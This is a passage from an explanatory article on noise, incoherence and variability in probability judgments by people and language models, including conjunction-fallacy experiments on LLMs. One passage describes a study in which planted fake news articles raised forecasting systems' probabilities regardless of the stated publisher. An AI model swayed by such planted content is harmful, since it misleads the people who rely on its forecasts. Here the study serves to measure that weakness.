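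Another possibility is that people draw fewer samples for "A and B", since they have to check two conditions in each case. Take P(A) = 0.10, P(A and B) = 0.08 and a flat prior. With eight samples for A and two for "A and B", the averages are:

A: (8 × 0.10 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.18

A and B: (2 × 0.08 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.29

The average answer for "A and B" is now wrongly the higher one, and "A and B" gets the higher answer about 84% of the time. Averaging repeated answers would therefore make the fallacy more certain to appear. A later version of Costello and Watts's model reaches the same result by assuming that misreading is more common for "A and B".

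The reversal happens only if the two underlying probabilities are close enough. With P(A) = 0.50 and P(A and B) = 0.20, the same sample sizes give averages of 0.50 and 0.35, which are in the right order.

Crupi and Tentori (2016) dispute that noise explains the known biases in human judgment. People sometimes judge that, given A, C is more likely than B, yet also judge "A and B" more likely than "A and C". This is hard for noise models to explain, because a pull toward 0.5 cannot reverse the order of two estimates. Zhu and colleagues concede that the basic Bayesian Sampler cannot explain the finding, but Costello and Watts reply that their model can, with suitable parameter values.

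### Probabilistic identities

Both models also predict how incoherent the answers to a whole group of questions should be. The predictions use probabilistic identities, which are sums and differences of probabilities that must equal zero. Suppose A has an underlying probability of 0.30, B has 0.50, and both happen together with probability 0.20. With d = 0.1, the average answers are:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
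|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| A but not B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| B but not A | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Three identities combine these answers in different ways:

- A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) = 0.34 + 0.50 − 0.26 − 0.58 = 0
- A + (B but not A) − (A or B) = 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.58 = 0.10
- (A but not B) + (B but not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) = 0.18 + 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.58 = 0.20

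Each average answer has the form (1 − 2d)p + d. The parts with p cancel in every identity, because the underlying probabilities are coherent. What remains is one d for each positive term, minus one d for each negative term. An identity with equally many of both therefore averages zero. One surplus positive term leaves d, which is β/(N + 2β) in the Bayesian Sampler, and two leave twice that. (If people draw fewer samples for combined events, the terms no longer cancel exactly.)

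The human results come close to this pattern. In Costello and Watts's second experiment, 66 students judged nine pairs of weather events on a scale from 0 to 100. Two balanced identities averaged −3.9 and 3.8 points. Four identities with one surplus term averaged about 25 points, and two with a surplus of two averaged about 51. Students with larger deviations also committed the conjunction fallacy more often, as expected if noise caused both. But part of this correlation is automatic, because an answer for "A and B" that is too high increases both measures.

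A deviation of 25 points means d is 0.25. In the Bayesian Sampler, this requires N = 2β, or just two samples with a flat prior. Zhu and colleagues estimated a more realistic prior, β = 0.27, from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" or "likely". With that prior, N would be about half a sample, so a prior of this kind seems too weak to explain these deviations.

The identities can't by themselves show that random error causes the deviations, because any rule of the form "answer = a × p + b" produces deviations of b, 2b and so on, whether or not it involves random error. For example, someone who answered 0.5 to every question would get deviations of 0, 0.5 and 1. The identities also don't show which value answers are pulled toward, because the deviations depend only on b. In experiments with dice rolls, Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) found that people's answers moved toward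 values below 0.5, and that answers in that range also varied the most. They explain in *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* that an asymmetric prior in the Bayesian Sampler can account for this pattern of variability, but the biasing mechanism in Costello and Watts's model cannot.

### How variable the answers should be

Since the two models predict the same average answers to these questions, researchers have looked for differences in the variance. In Costello and Watts's original model, the person goes through the same memories every time. Only the misreadings change, so the variance is the same for likely and unlikely events.

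Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, instead treat it as a sampling model, in which the person draws N new cases each time and misreads some of them. Each case then counts as a hit with probability M, where M is the average answer. The variance follows from the binomial distribution:

variance with misreading = M(1 − M)/N

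The variance of the Bayesian Sampler can take a similar form:

variance with a prior = [M(1 − M) − d(1 − d)]/N

Here are all three versions with d = 0.1, which in the last column comes from eight samples and a flat prior:

| Underlying probability | Average answer | Variance: 100 fixed memories, misreading | Variance: 8 new samples, misreading | Variance: 8 new samples, prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
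| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.0113 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.0009 | 0.0185 | 0.0072 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0009 | 0.0313 | 0.0200 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.0009 | 0.0185 | 0.0072 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.0113 | 0 |

In the last two columns, plotting variance against the average answer gives an upside-down U. With a prior, the curve is lower and reaches zero at 0.10 and 0.90. An event that never happens produces no hits in any sample, so the answer is always (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.10. With misreading, the answers still vary when their average is 0.10.

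Sundh and colleagues used linear regression to look for this difference in people's repeated judgments, and the results favored the Bayesian Sampler. The inverted U alone would not have been enough evidence, because numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of M can't have a variance above M(1 − M), so the variance has to shrink to zero at both ends of the scale whatever the cause.

Conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day, offer another way to compare the models. Costello and Watts's model estimates them as the ratio of two noisy counts, while the Bayesian Sampler pulls them toward 0.5 like any other probability. As a result, the models disagree about this identity:

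P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) − P(A) = 0

Costello and Watts's model predicts an average of zero. The Bayesian Sampler predicts a positive value if A and B are both rare and tend to occur together, and a negative value if both are common. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about "icy" and "frosty" weather, and about "normal" and "typical" weather. Seven of eight averages for this and similar identities differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts.

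The evidence was less clear when they fitted both models to the full distribution of individual answers. The Bayesian Sampler did better when they assumed people draw at most 17 samples, but not when they allowed more. They also note that a modified version of Costello and Watts's model could make the same average predictions for conditional probabilities.

### The first test on language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied both the identities and the variance analysis to language models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All four models are now several generations old.

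The questions covered 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs described the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The other twelve concerned politics, technology and society, for example whether cities would ban fossil-fuel vehicles and whether a third of new cars would be electric by 2025. For each pair, the models gave separate probabilities for the six events in the table of identities above, for a total of 144 questions per model. Zhu and Griffiths instructed the models to reply with only a number between 0 and 1. They used temperatures of 0 and 1, and ran each question five times at temperature 1.

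All four models were incoherent in the same way as people, with larger deviations for identities that had more surplus positive terms. The variance between runs was also highest for average answers near the middle of the scale, as it is in people. In both families, the larger model had smaller deviations, less variance, and answers less compressed toward the middle, but no model was fully coherent.

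Because the pattern appeared in all four models, Zhu and Griffiths argue that it is inherent in models that generate text one token at a time. This is a strong conclusion from two model families. The models learned from human writing, so they may instead have picked up the compressed estimates that people write down.

### Does the test favor the Bayesian Sampler?

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the answers do not qualitatively separate the two noise-based models. They nevertheless consider the Bayesian Sampler the better description.

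The identities can't support this preference, because both models predict the same deviations. The models made different predictions for people's conditional probabilities, but the six questions did not include these.

The results at temperature 0 are hard to explain by random variation between runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths reported that a higher temperature only slightly increased the average incoherence, so most of it was already present at temperature 0, when the models always picked the most probable token. Random error could still play a role if it differed between questions but stayed the same across runs, as noise in the BIN model can. A fixed rule such as "answer = 0.8p + 0.1" would explain the deviations just as well.

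The inverted U counts against Costello and Watts's original model, in which the variance is constant, but both the sampling version of that model and the Bayesian Sampler predict it. These two differ in where the curve reaches zero, which is hard to establish from five runs per question. If answers are normally distributed, a variance estimated from five of them has a standard error of about 70% of its true value. Combining many questions reduces this error but doesn't remove the effect of rounding. A model that rounds every estimate between 0.03 and 0.07 to 0.05 has zero variance at an average of 0.05, which looks just like the effect of a prior.

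Rounding of this kind is common. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, collected 960 stated probabilities at temperature 0 from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. The answers took only eight different values, and 70% were either 0.05 or 0.95.

The main argument that Zhu and Griffiths give for the Bayesian Sampler is theoretical. If the order of the tokens in a prompt did not matter, a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti would allow us to rewrite a language model's prediction of the next token as Bayesian inference:

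p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | θ) p(θ | prompt) dθ

Here θ is the underlying probability of the event. According to this equation, the model behaves as if it used a prior to infer θ from the prompt and then answered based on θ. Word order does matter, and Zhu and Griffiths present the assumption that it doesn't only as a useful approximation at the level of meaning. They also assume that the model reports θ truthfully.

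Even with these assumptions, the argument does not yield the Bayesian Sampler's variance formula. It assumes that the model answers with the most probable value of θ, which corresponds to temperature 0, where repeated answers hardly vary. At temperature 1, the answer would be a random draw from the model's distribution over θ. If this is the Beta distribution from the Bayesian Sampler, the variance between runs is M(1 − M)/(N + 2β + 1). Plotted against M, this variance is again an inverted U, but it reaches zero only when M is 0 or 1, as it does with misreading. The preference for the Bayesian Sampler is therefore best read as a hypothesis that the experiment could not test.

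The descriptive result is better supported, and it may have a practical use. If a model's average answers follow (1 − 2d)p + d, researchers can estimate d from the identities without waiting for outcomes, and then undo the pull toward 0.5. With d = 0.1, an average answer of 0.18 would become (0.18 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.10. Zhu and Griffiths suggest in general terms that correcting incoherence could make models' probabilities more accurate, but they did not try it.

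### Later work on newer models

As of late 2026, no one seems to have repeated the full test on newer models. Recent studies of coherence use other rules and methods. *Latent Coherence* (2026), for instance, tests seven frontier models on a different identity, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses forecasting questions. A repeat would need conditional probabilities and many more than five runs per question to distinguish between the two noise-based models.

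One result from Li and colleagues suggests that the human pattern is not universal. They asked separate yes-or-no questions about three labels for a text, exactly one of which applied. Both noise-based models predict that the three average answers sum to (1 − 2d) + 3d = 1 + d, which is at least 1. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, fits this prediction with an average sum of 1.14. The token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B summed to only 0.71, which would require d to be −0.29. A negative d makes no sense as a probability of misreading or as the effect of a prior.

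## Experiments that repeat the question

Researchers often measure repeat consistency as a side check in a larger study, and three such checks from 2026 give an idea of how much a model's estimates vary.

### How far answers move when only the run changes

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* presents AuditForecast, a system that searches the web, calculates a starting probability and adjusts it for recent news. Its developers ran the whole process five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the five forecasts averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. It was below 0.10 for about 95% of the questions.

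Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, studied how fake news articles can mislead forecasting systems. To measure how much forecasts change without fake articles, they ran a system based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, twice on 500 questions. The two forecasts for a question differed by 0.06 on average. For 12% of the questions, one forecast was above 0.5 and the other below.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* reports the third check. GPT-5.4 played the chief financial officers (CFOs) of real companies and rated optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, so its answers were not probabilities. Ratings from three identical calls had an average standard deviation of 2.22 points, and about 96% of the variance lay between survey items.

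The three designs hold different things fixed:

| Study | Same in every run | Free to vary | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* | Question, prompt, model | Sampling, web searches, the data they return | 5 |
| Lu and Zhang | Question, prompt, model, archive of news articles | Sampling, including the search queries that the model writes | 2 |
| *CFOs Meet LLMs* | Company profile, prompt, model name | Sampling, web searches | 3 |

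Lu and Zhang's 0.06 is an average difference between two forecasts, so it isn't directly comparable with a standard deviation. If the noise follows a normal distribution, two draws differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations, which makes the standard deviation about 0.053. But each of their forecasts was the median of five answers. If the five answers varied independently, their median would have 54% of the standard deviation of a single answer, so the standard deviation of single answers would be about 0.10. If most of the variation came from different search queries, the five answers would share it, and the standard deviation of single answers would be not much more than 0.053. The true figure is probably between the two, which is higher than AuditForecast's 0.041, but the models, questions and search methods all differ, so it is hard to say why.

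The system's forecasts averaged 0.49, so many were probably close to 0.5, which would explain why a difference of only 0.06 moved 12% of them across it. On those questions, someone who acts on any forecast above 0.5 would have made opposite decisions depending on which run they used.

The AuditForecast study also suggests where the variation comes from. After calculating the starting probability, the model lists recent developments and multiplies the odds by a number for each. Different runs often described the same development in different words. With GPT-5.4, the multipliers for such a development moved the odds in the same direction 86% of the time, and the logarithm of their size had a standard deviation of 0.074. A change of 0.074 in log-odds moves a forecast of 0.50 by less than 0.02. Much of the remaining variation presumably comes from the starting probability and which developments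 the model includes.

One forecast that the developers print in full shows how sensitive the starting probability can be. The question was whether Apple's stock would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. The model used this formula:

starting probability = 1 − Φ(ln(300/S)/σ)

S is the latest price and σ is the size of a typical daily change. With S = $296.71 and σ = 1.53%, the result is 0.24. The model got σ by blending two sources, but either source alone would have given almost the same probability (0.23 from past prices, 0.24 from option prices). The choice of S matters much more, since the previous day's closing price of $297.84 would have given 0.32. Two runs that find different quotes can therefore differ by 0.08 even if everything else is the same.

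The CFO study's 96% would have been about 70% if the noise had been the same but the standard deviation between survey items had been 5 points instead of about 16. The prompts also helped the model repeat its predictions. For people who had answered earlier surveys, the prompt listed their past answers and the model's past predictions for them, with an instruction to stay consistent with both unless new information contradicted them. Without this history and instruction, a model's predictions would probably vary more.

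A mean and standard deviation can also hide a split between runs. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models and people the same psychology experiments, with ten runs per model. In one experiment, Fred says that his new laptop cost $51, and the task is to give a probability for each of ten possible prices. In five runs, Claude Opus put 90% to 95% on $51. In the other five, it gave all ten prices the same number, or 10% each after rescaling. The mean for $51 was therefore about 50%, which no run gave, and the standard deviation was about 40 percentage points. The model seems to have read the question in two different ways.

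### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, but not all of the variation. *Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists three other causes: providers sometimes update a model without notice, computers round numbers, and some models route each token through only a few of their many components, called experts. Some models don't let users set the temperature.

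A computer rounds each number to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions for every token.

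But rounding alone can't explain why the same request gives different results, since a computer that repeats the same steps makes the same rounding errors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that the differences don't come mainly from graphics processors doing many additions at once and finishing them in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a graphics processor 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

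According to the lab, the main cause is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control, so two identical requests can get slightly different results.

These differences are tiny, and they change the text only if the two most probable tokens are almost tied. But once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. The lab sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, which all began with the same 102 tokens.

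A reply that consists only of a probability is far shorter than 102 tokens, so it should vary little at temperature 0, except where two numbers are almost equally likely. When a model writes several pages of reasoning before giving its number, there are many more points where two tokens are almost equally likely.

The lab also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the lab's version and 34.35% for LMSYS's own. LMSYS's software also lets users fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws, which makes runs repeatable even at higher temperatures. This helps other researchers check a result, but it doesn't make the answer more representative, because a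 repeatable draw is still only one draw from the model's distribution.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure the variation that remains when a system's temperature is set to 0. Their background temperature is the temperature that would produce the same amount of variation. A system with no hidden randomness has a background temperature of 0. The measure allows comparisons between providers, but it applies to text in general and does not show how much a stated probability changes.

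### Changing the prompt

Lu and Zhang also gave their 500 questions to a second version of the Qwen system. Its prompt stressed how often such events happen and told the model to discount speculative news, and a stricter filter let fewer articles through. The average forecast fell from 0.49 to 0.39. Without any articles, the first version averaged 0.33.

Random differences of 0.06 per question almost cancel in an average over 500 questions, so these shifts are real effects of the design. But the filter changed at the same time as the wording, so the drop from 0.49 to 0.39 can't be attributed to the wording alone.

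Lu and Zhang attached the names of different publishers, from major news agencies to obscure websites, to the same fake articles. The articles raised the average forecast by almost the same amount each time (0.215, 0.212 and 0.214). A careful reader would consider the source, so this stability is a weakness.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha gave people and models the same decisions about risks and trade-offs. According to NTU Singapore's summary, *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, models answered identical scenarios very consistently but reacted sharply to minor changes, often more sharply than people did. Resending one fixed prompt can therefore make a model look more stable than it is in practice.

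The language of the prompt can also change how much a model's answers vary. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose at random. In one task, the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.73 on an index of randomness in English, but 0 in Chinese. Choosing at random differs from estimating a probability, but the result is a reason not to assume that a spread measured with one prompt applies to another.

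### Changing the model or the day

Four forecasting systems gave probabilities of 0.75, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.19 on the question of whether Apple's stock would close above $300, which it did not. The last two systems both ran on GPT-5.4, but their forecasts differed by 0.24, about six times the average standard deviation between AuditForecast's runs.

Much of this gap may come from differences in the evidence each system used. AuditForecast, which gave 0.19, used an overnight price of $296.71. The system that gave 0.43 had found an unconfirmed hint of a price around $299.85, and at that price AuditForecast's formula would have started from 0.49. The forecast of 0.75 relied on news from mid-May and did not mention the latest closing price. The example also has only one run per system, and AuditForecast's developers chose it to show their system's strengths.

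Lu and Zhang's averages are based on far more questions. Without news articles, the average forecast was 0.33 for Qwen and 0.42 for Hermes, another small open model. With articles, the averages were 0.49 and 0.48. The articles seem to have raised both averages to about the same level, but the two models may still have disagreed on individual questions.

The largest comparisons of models measured ratings rather than probabilities. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, seven models from different companies scored 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. Each model received the same transcripts and prompts at temperature 0. On average, only 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between the texts. Another 33.4% was level noise, meaning differences between the models' average scores. This can include very little variation between runs, which averages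 out almost entirely over 1,946 texts. The remaining 32.2% combines run noise with stable pattern noise, meaning consistent differences in how the models score particular texts.

Models disagreed in this way about a call in which managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed the possible effects of import tariffs. OpenAI's model rated the political risk at 0.75, citing the tariffs. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs but rated the risk at 0.00 because it did not classify them as political risk. These scores resemble probabilities but don't measure the chance of any particular event.

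Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found similar problems in ratings of how exposed occupations are to AI. They gave three frontier models the same tasks and scoring rules. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. One estimate of AI's effect on US counties was negative and statistically significant when based on some models' ratings, but positive and not significant when based on others'.

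We can't tell from these studies how much models would disagree about probabilities. They might disagree less about forecasts than about "political risk", because an event either happens or doesn't, while political risk can be defined in different ways. But a precise definition did not guarantee agreement in the earnings study. Of all the measures in that study, the models agreed least on the share of specific terms, such as names and dates, in a text. They counted the terms differently and also got the length of the texts wrong.

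The earnings study repeated three of its measures on 250 calls with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, and these newer models agreed with each other more than the older ones had. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific terms, from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers, and from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment.

Much less is known about how the day a prompt is run affects the answer. According to the CFO study, rerunning its prompts later would probably give different numbers, because OpenAI can change the model behind the name "GPT-5.4". The study includes a repeat with Gemma 4, an open model from Google that ran on the team's own computers, where nobody else can update it. To limit the problem, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 requests to each of six models within about three minutes and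 recorded the version that each reply came from.

An experiment on whether the day of asking affects the estimates would repeat the same prompts weeks apart. For forecasts, it would also have to keep the evidence fixed, so that changes caused by new information don't count as noise. No one seems to have published such an experiment for stated probabilities.

### Comparing models with people

Wu and colleagues compared the spread of a model's answers over ten runs with the spread of human answers to the same questions. At temperature 1, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. Experiments by Feng and colleagues had broadly similar results.

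The human spread comes from many people who each answered once, so it includes lasting differences between them, while ten runs of one model contain only occasion noise. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that a model is steadier than a person. A group of different models would be a fairer match for a human crowd, and the seven models in the earnings study disagreed a lot, even though each was probably quite consistent with itself.

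The narrow spread is still a problem for researchers who use a model in place of a human sample, as it was in Jang and colleagues' survey experiment. Telling the model more about each person helps, as the CFO study shows. Within a typical survey quarter, the simulated CFOs' ratings had 75% of the spread of the real ratings. The figure was 90% for people whose earlier answers were in the prompt, but only 26% for people answering for the first time. Each simulated rating was an average of three calls, so the spread came mostly from differences between the prompts rather than random draws.

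### Why a narrow spread is not enough

A model can give the same wrong answer almost every time it is asked. In one of Wu and colleagues' image experiments, participants saw an object under a cloth and chose which of two objects it was. It was a bicycle, and 97% of people got it right, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table in all ten runs and Claude Opus did so in nine. The researchers picked this example because the models did so badly on it.

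In Lu and Zhang's results, overestimation added far more to the first Qwen system's error than noise between runs did. The system had a Brier score of 0.250, the same as answering 0.5 every time. Its average forecast was 0.49, but only 15% of the events happened. This overestimate of 0.34 contributes 0.34² = 0.116 to the score, while the noise between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.053, contributes only about 0.003. A user who reran the system and saw the forecast move by 0.06 could not have told from this that forecasts were too high on average by almost six times as much.

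A narrow spread is also compatible with great uncertainty about the event. A good model asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads answers 0.5 every time, so the spread is zero even though heads and tails are equally likely. The spread measures how stable the estimate is under particular settings. Lowering the temperature narrows the spread without giving the model any more information about the event.

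A gap in a model's knowledge can lead to the same guess in every run, so the spread is also a poor measure of the uncertainty in the model's estimate. Asking the model how confident it is may not help. In the earnings study, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.52 over all calls and slightly lower, at 0.48, for calls on which both models were relatively confident.

### Favorite numbers

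About 30% of the confidence figures in the earnings study were exactly 0.80. Models tend to give certain numbers more often than others, as with the 960 probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, which took only eight different values. This tendency can hide variation between runs.

Suppose a model's underlying estimate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the model rounds it to the nearest tenth. If the estimates center on 0.70, almost 99% of the answers will be 0.70, and five runs will all agree 94% of the time, making the model look perfectly consistent. If the estimates center on 0.75, half of the answers will be 0.70 and half 0.80. The standard deviation of the answers will then be 0.05, two and a half times that of the underlying estimates.

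Averaging more runs does not fully solve the problem, because rounding can turn part of the variation into a small bias. If the estimates center on 0.72, about 93% of the answers will be 0.70 and the rest 0.80, so the average will settle at about 0.707.

In the extreme case, a model gives the same number whatever the question. Two of the seven models in the earnings study rated political risk at 0.00 for more than 99% of the calls. The other five rated it above zero for 12% to 42% of the same calls. The first two models would probably have been almost perfectly consistent if rerun, but their ratings did almost nothing to distinguish one company from another.

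Some of these habits probably come from training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, both creates and strengthens preferences for certain numbers. However, that finding is about models choosing numbers at random, when they tend to choose 3 and 7. Stated probabilities cluster at different values, such as 0.05, 0.80 and 0.95.

AuditForecast is less exposed to this problem because it calculates its final probability with a formula. Its forecast for Apple was 0.186 before rounding, a number a model would be unlikely to pick on its own. Its standard deviation of 0.041 is therefore probably closer to the real variation than a figure from a model that names a probability directly. For such a model, researchers who can see the token probabilities could check whether 0.80 was almost as likely as the 0.70 that appeared in every run.

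## Experiments on the conjunction fallacy

The best-known test of the conjunction fallacy is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judged whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For example, if 5 of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and 4 of the 5 are active feminists, the two probabilities are 5% and 4%.

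Psychologists disagree about how much of the conjunction fallacy is faulty reasoning. In everyday speech "probable" can mean "plausible", and Linda's activism makes "feminist bank teller" the more plausible description. "And" can also be ambiguous, as in "Teachers and parents came to the meeting", which includes parents who don't teach. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) lists the misreading of "and" alongside two other proposed causes: people may judge by how well Linda fits a stereotype, or they may average the probabilities of the two parts. Averaging 5% for "bank teller" and 80% for "feminist" would give 42.5% for both together, more than for "bank teller" alone. Language models may have learned any of these habits from human writing.

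### Results from 2023 and 2024

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* that ChatGPT at first consistently gave the wrong answer to the Linda problem. One of them described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The team therefore wrote a new problem about a woman with long hair and a colorful coat who sits reading in a café. Respondents had to choose whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, chose "an artist who likes to read" in 18 of 20 runs, and 10 of 20 people chose it.

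The new problem has no "and" in its answers, so misreading that word can't explain the errors. One weakness is that someone who sits reading in a café very probably likes to read. If she certainly does, the two answers are equally probable, and neither choice breaks the conjunction rule.

Chadimová and colleagues gave the same problem to GPT-4 and Llama 2, which both chose the longer answer in all 20 runs. GPT-4's explanation was that the woman's reading implied she liked to read. Two early reasoning models did better. OpenAI's o3-mini was right in 6 of 10 runs, and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking was right in all 10. These results come from only one question. The problem and its answer had also been in print for some time by then, so both may have been in the models' training data.

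Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, compared Linda directly with a newly invented character. Mary is a vegetarian student of natural sciences who has three dogs, and she is either a waitress, or a waitress who is active in the environmental cause. They asked about both women in two formats, a choice between two statements and a ranking of eight, with 68 runs of each. These are the shares of replies that put the single event above the conjunction:

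| Question | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, two statements | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| Mary, two statements | 42.6% | 58.8% |
| Linda, eight statements | 55.9% | 16.2% |
| Mary, eight statements | 26.5% | 41.2% |

ChatGPT did about as well as chance on the Mary problem with two statements. Nearly all replies to the short Linda problem mentioned the conjunction rule or the fallacy, but no reply about Mary did. Correct replies often gave poor reasons, such as that waitressing is a common job for students. Only 19.1% of ChatGPT's replies to the short Mary problem contained reasoning consistent with the rule. Gemini sometimes mentioned the fallacy and still chose the conjunction.

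### The token-bias study

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these early experiments in *A Peek into Token Bias*. They generated hundreds of new conjunction problems and made a second version of each, changing some details but keeping the logic the same. They say a model has a token bias if such a change shifts its answers in a predictable direction.

To test for this, they used McNemar's test, which ignores problems that the model gets right in both versions or wrong in both. Let b be the number of problems that it gets right only after the change, and c the number that it gets right only before. If the change makes no difference, each of these problems is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

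z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Values beyond about 2 in either direction rarely occur by chance. Jiang and colleagues ran many tests on nine models, so they also applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

The first change replaced the tempting detail with an irrelevant one. In one example, Kai is passionate about his cultural heritage, and the shorter answer says he is a law enforcement worker. The longer answer adds either that he takes part in cultural preservation groups or that he is learning the ukulele. Out of 400 problems, GPT-4o got 360 right only with the irrelevant detail and 5 right only with the tempting one, so z = 355/√365 = 18.6.

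This change also widens the gap between P(A) and P(A and B), because Kai is much less likely to be learning the ukulele than to be in a heritage group. So someone who compared two slightly noisy estimates would make fewer mistakes with the ukulele too. But noise that is equal for both answers should produce the fallacy at most half the time, as in Costello and Watts's model. GPT-4o was wrong on at least 90% of the 400 tempting problems, so equal noise can't be the whole explanation.

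The errors were also easy to remove. When the prompt included three solved examples, GPT-4o answered almost every problem correctly in both versions, and its scores on the two differed by only one problem.

A second experiment put one solved example into the prompt, either the Linda problem or a version about a man named Bob. Of 500 problems, GPT-4 Turbo got 110 right with the Linda example but wrong with the Bob example, and the reverse was true for 13. For GPT-4o the counts were 14 and 18, not a significant difference, but they were 64 and 22 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

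Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to the name "Linda", but the Bob example also has a different story, about an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company. It lists the conjunction first, while the Linda example lists it second. The conjunction also comes second in four of the five types of test problem that the paper's appendix describes. A model that copied the position of the correct answer from the example would therefore have done better after the Linda example, even if the name had no effect.

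A third experiment replaced the celebrities in the problems with unknown people. The paper's text reports a significant effect in every case, but its full results show one in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt.

All these models are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current models perform. The experimental designs are still worth studying, including their flaws.

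### Memory, format or rule

Newer models make fewer mistakes on the classic problems. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) took ten questions about beliefs from the psychology literature, including one on conjunctions, and gave them to models from 2023 and 2024. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten rationally, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

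There are three possible reasons for such progress. A model may have memorized the famous examples and their answers. It may have learned to recognize the format, a character sketch followed by a short and a long statement, and to pick the short one. Or it may apply the rule itself. Questions taken from the original experiments can't tell these apart, because all three lead to the right answer. Other questions can:

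| Question | Memorized example | Recognized format | Applied rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: "bank teller" or "bank teller and feminist" | Right | Right | Right |
| The same choice about a new character | No help | Right | Right |
| Linda: "bank teller" or "bank teller or feminist" | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

In the last row, the longer statement is more probable because it also covers feminists who aren't bank tellers. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) similarly changes the problem so that the well-known answer, "bank teller", is wrong. Its version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement.

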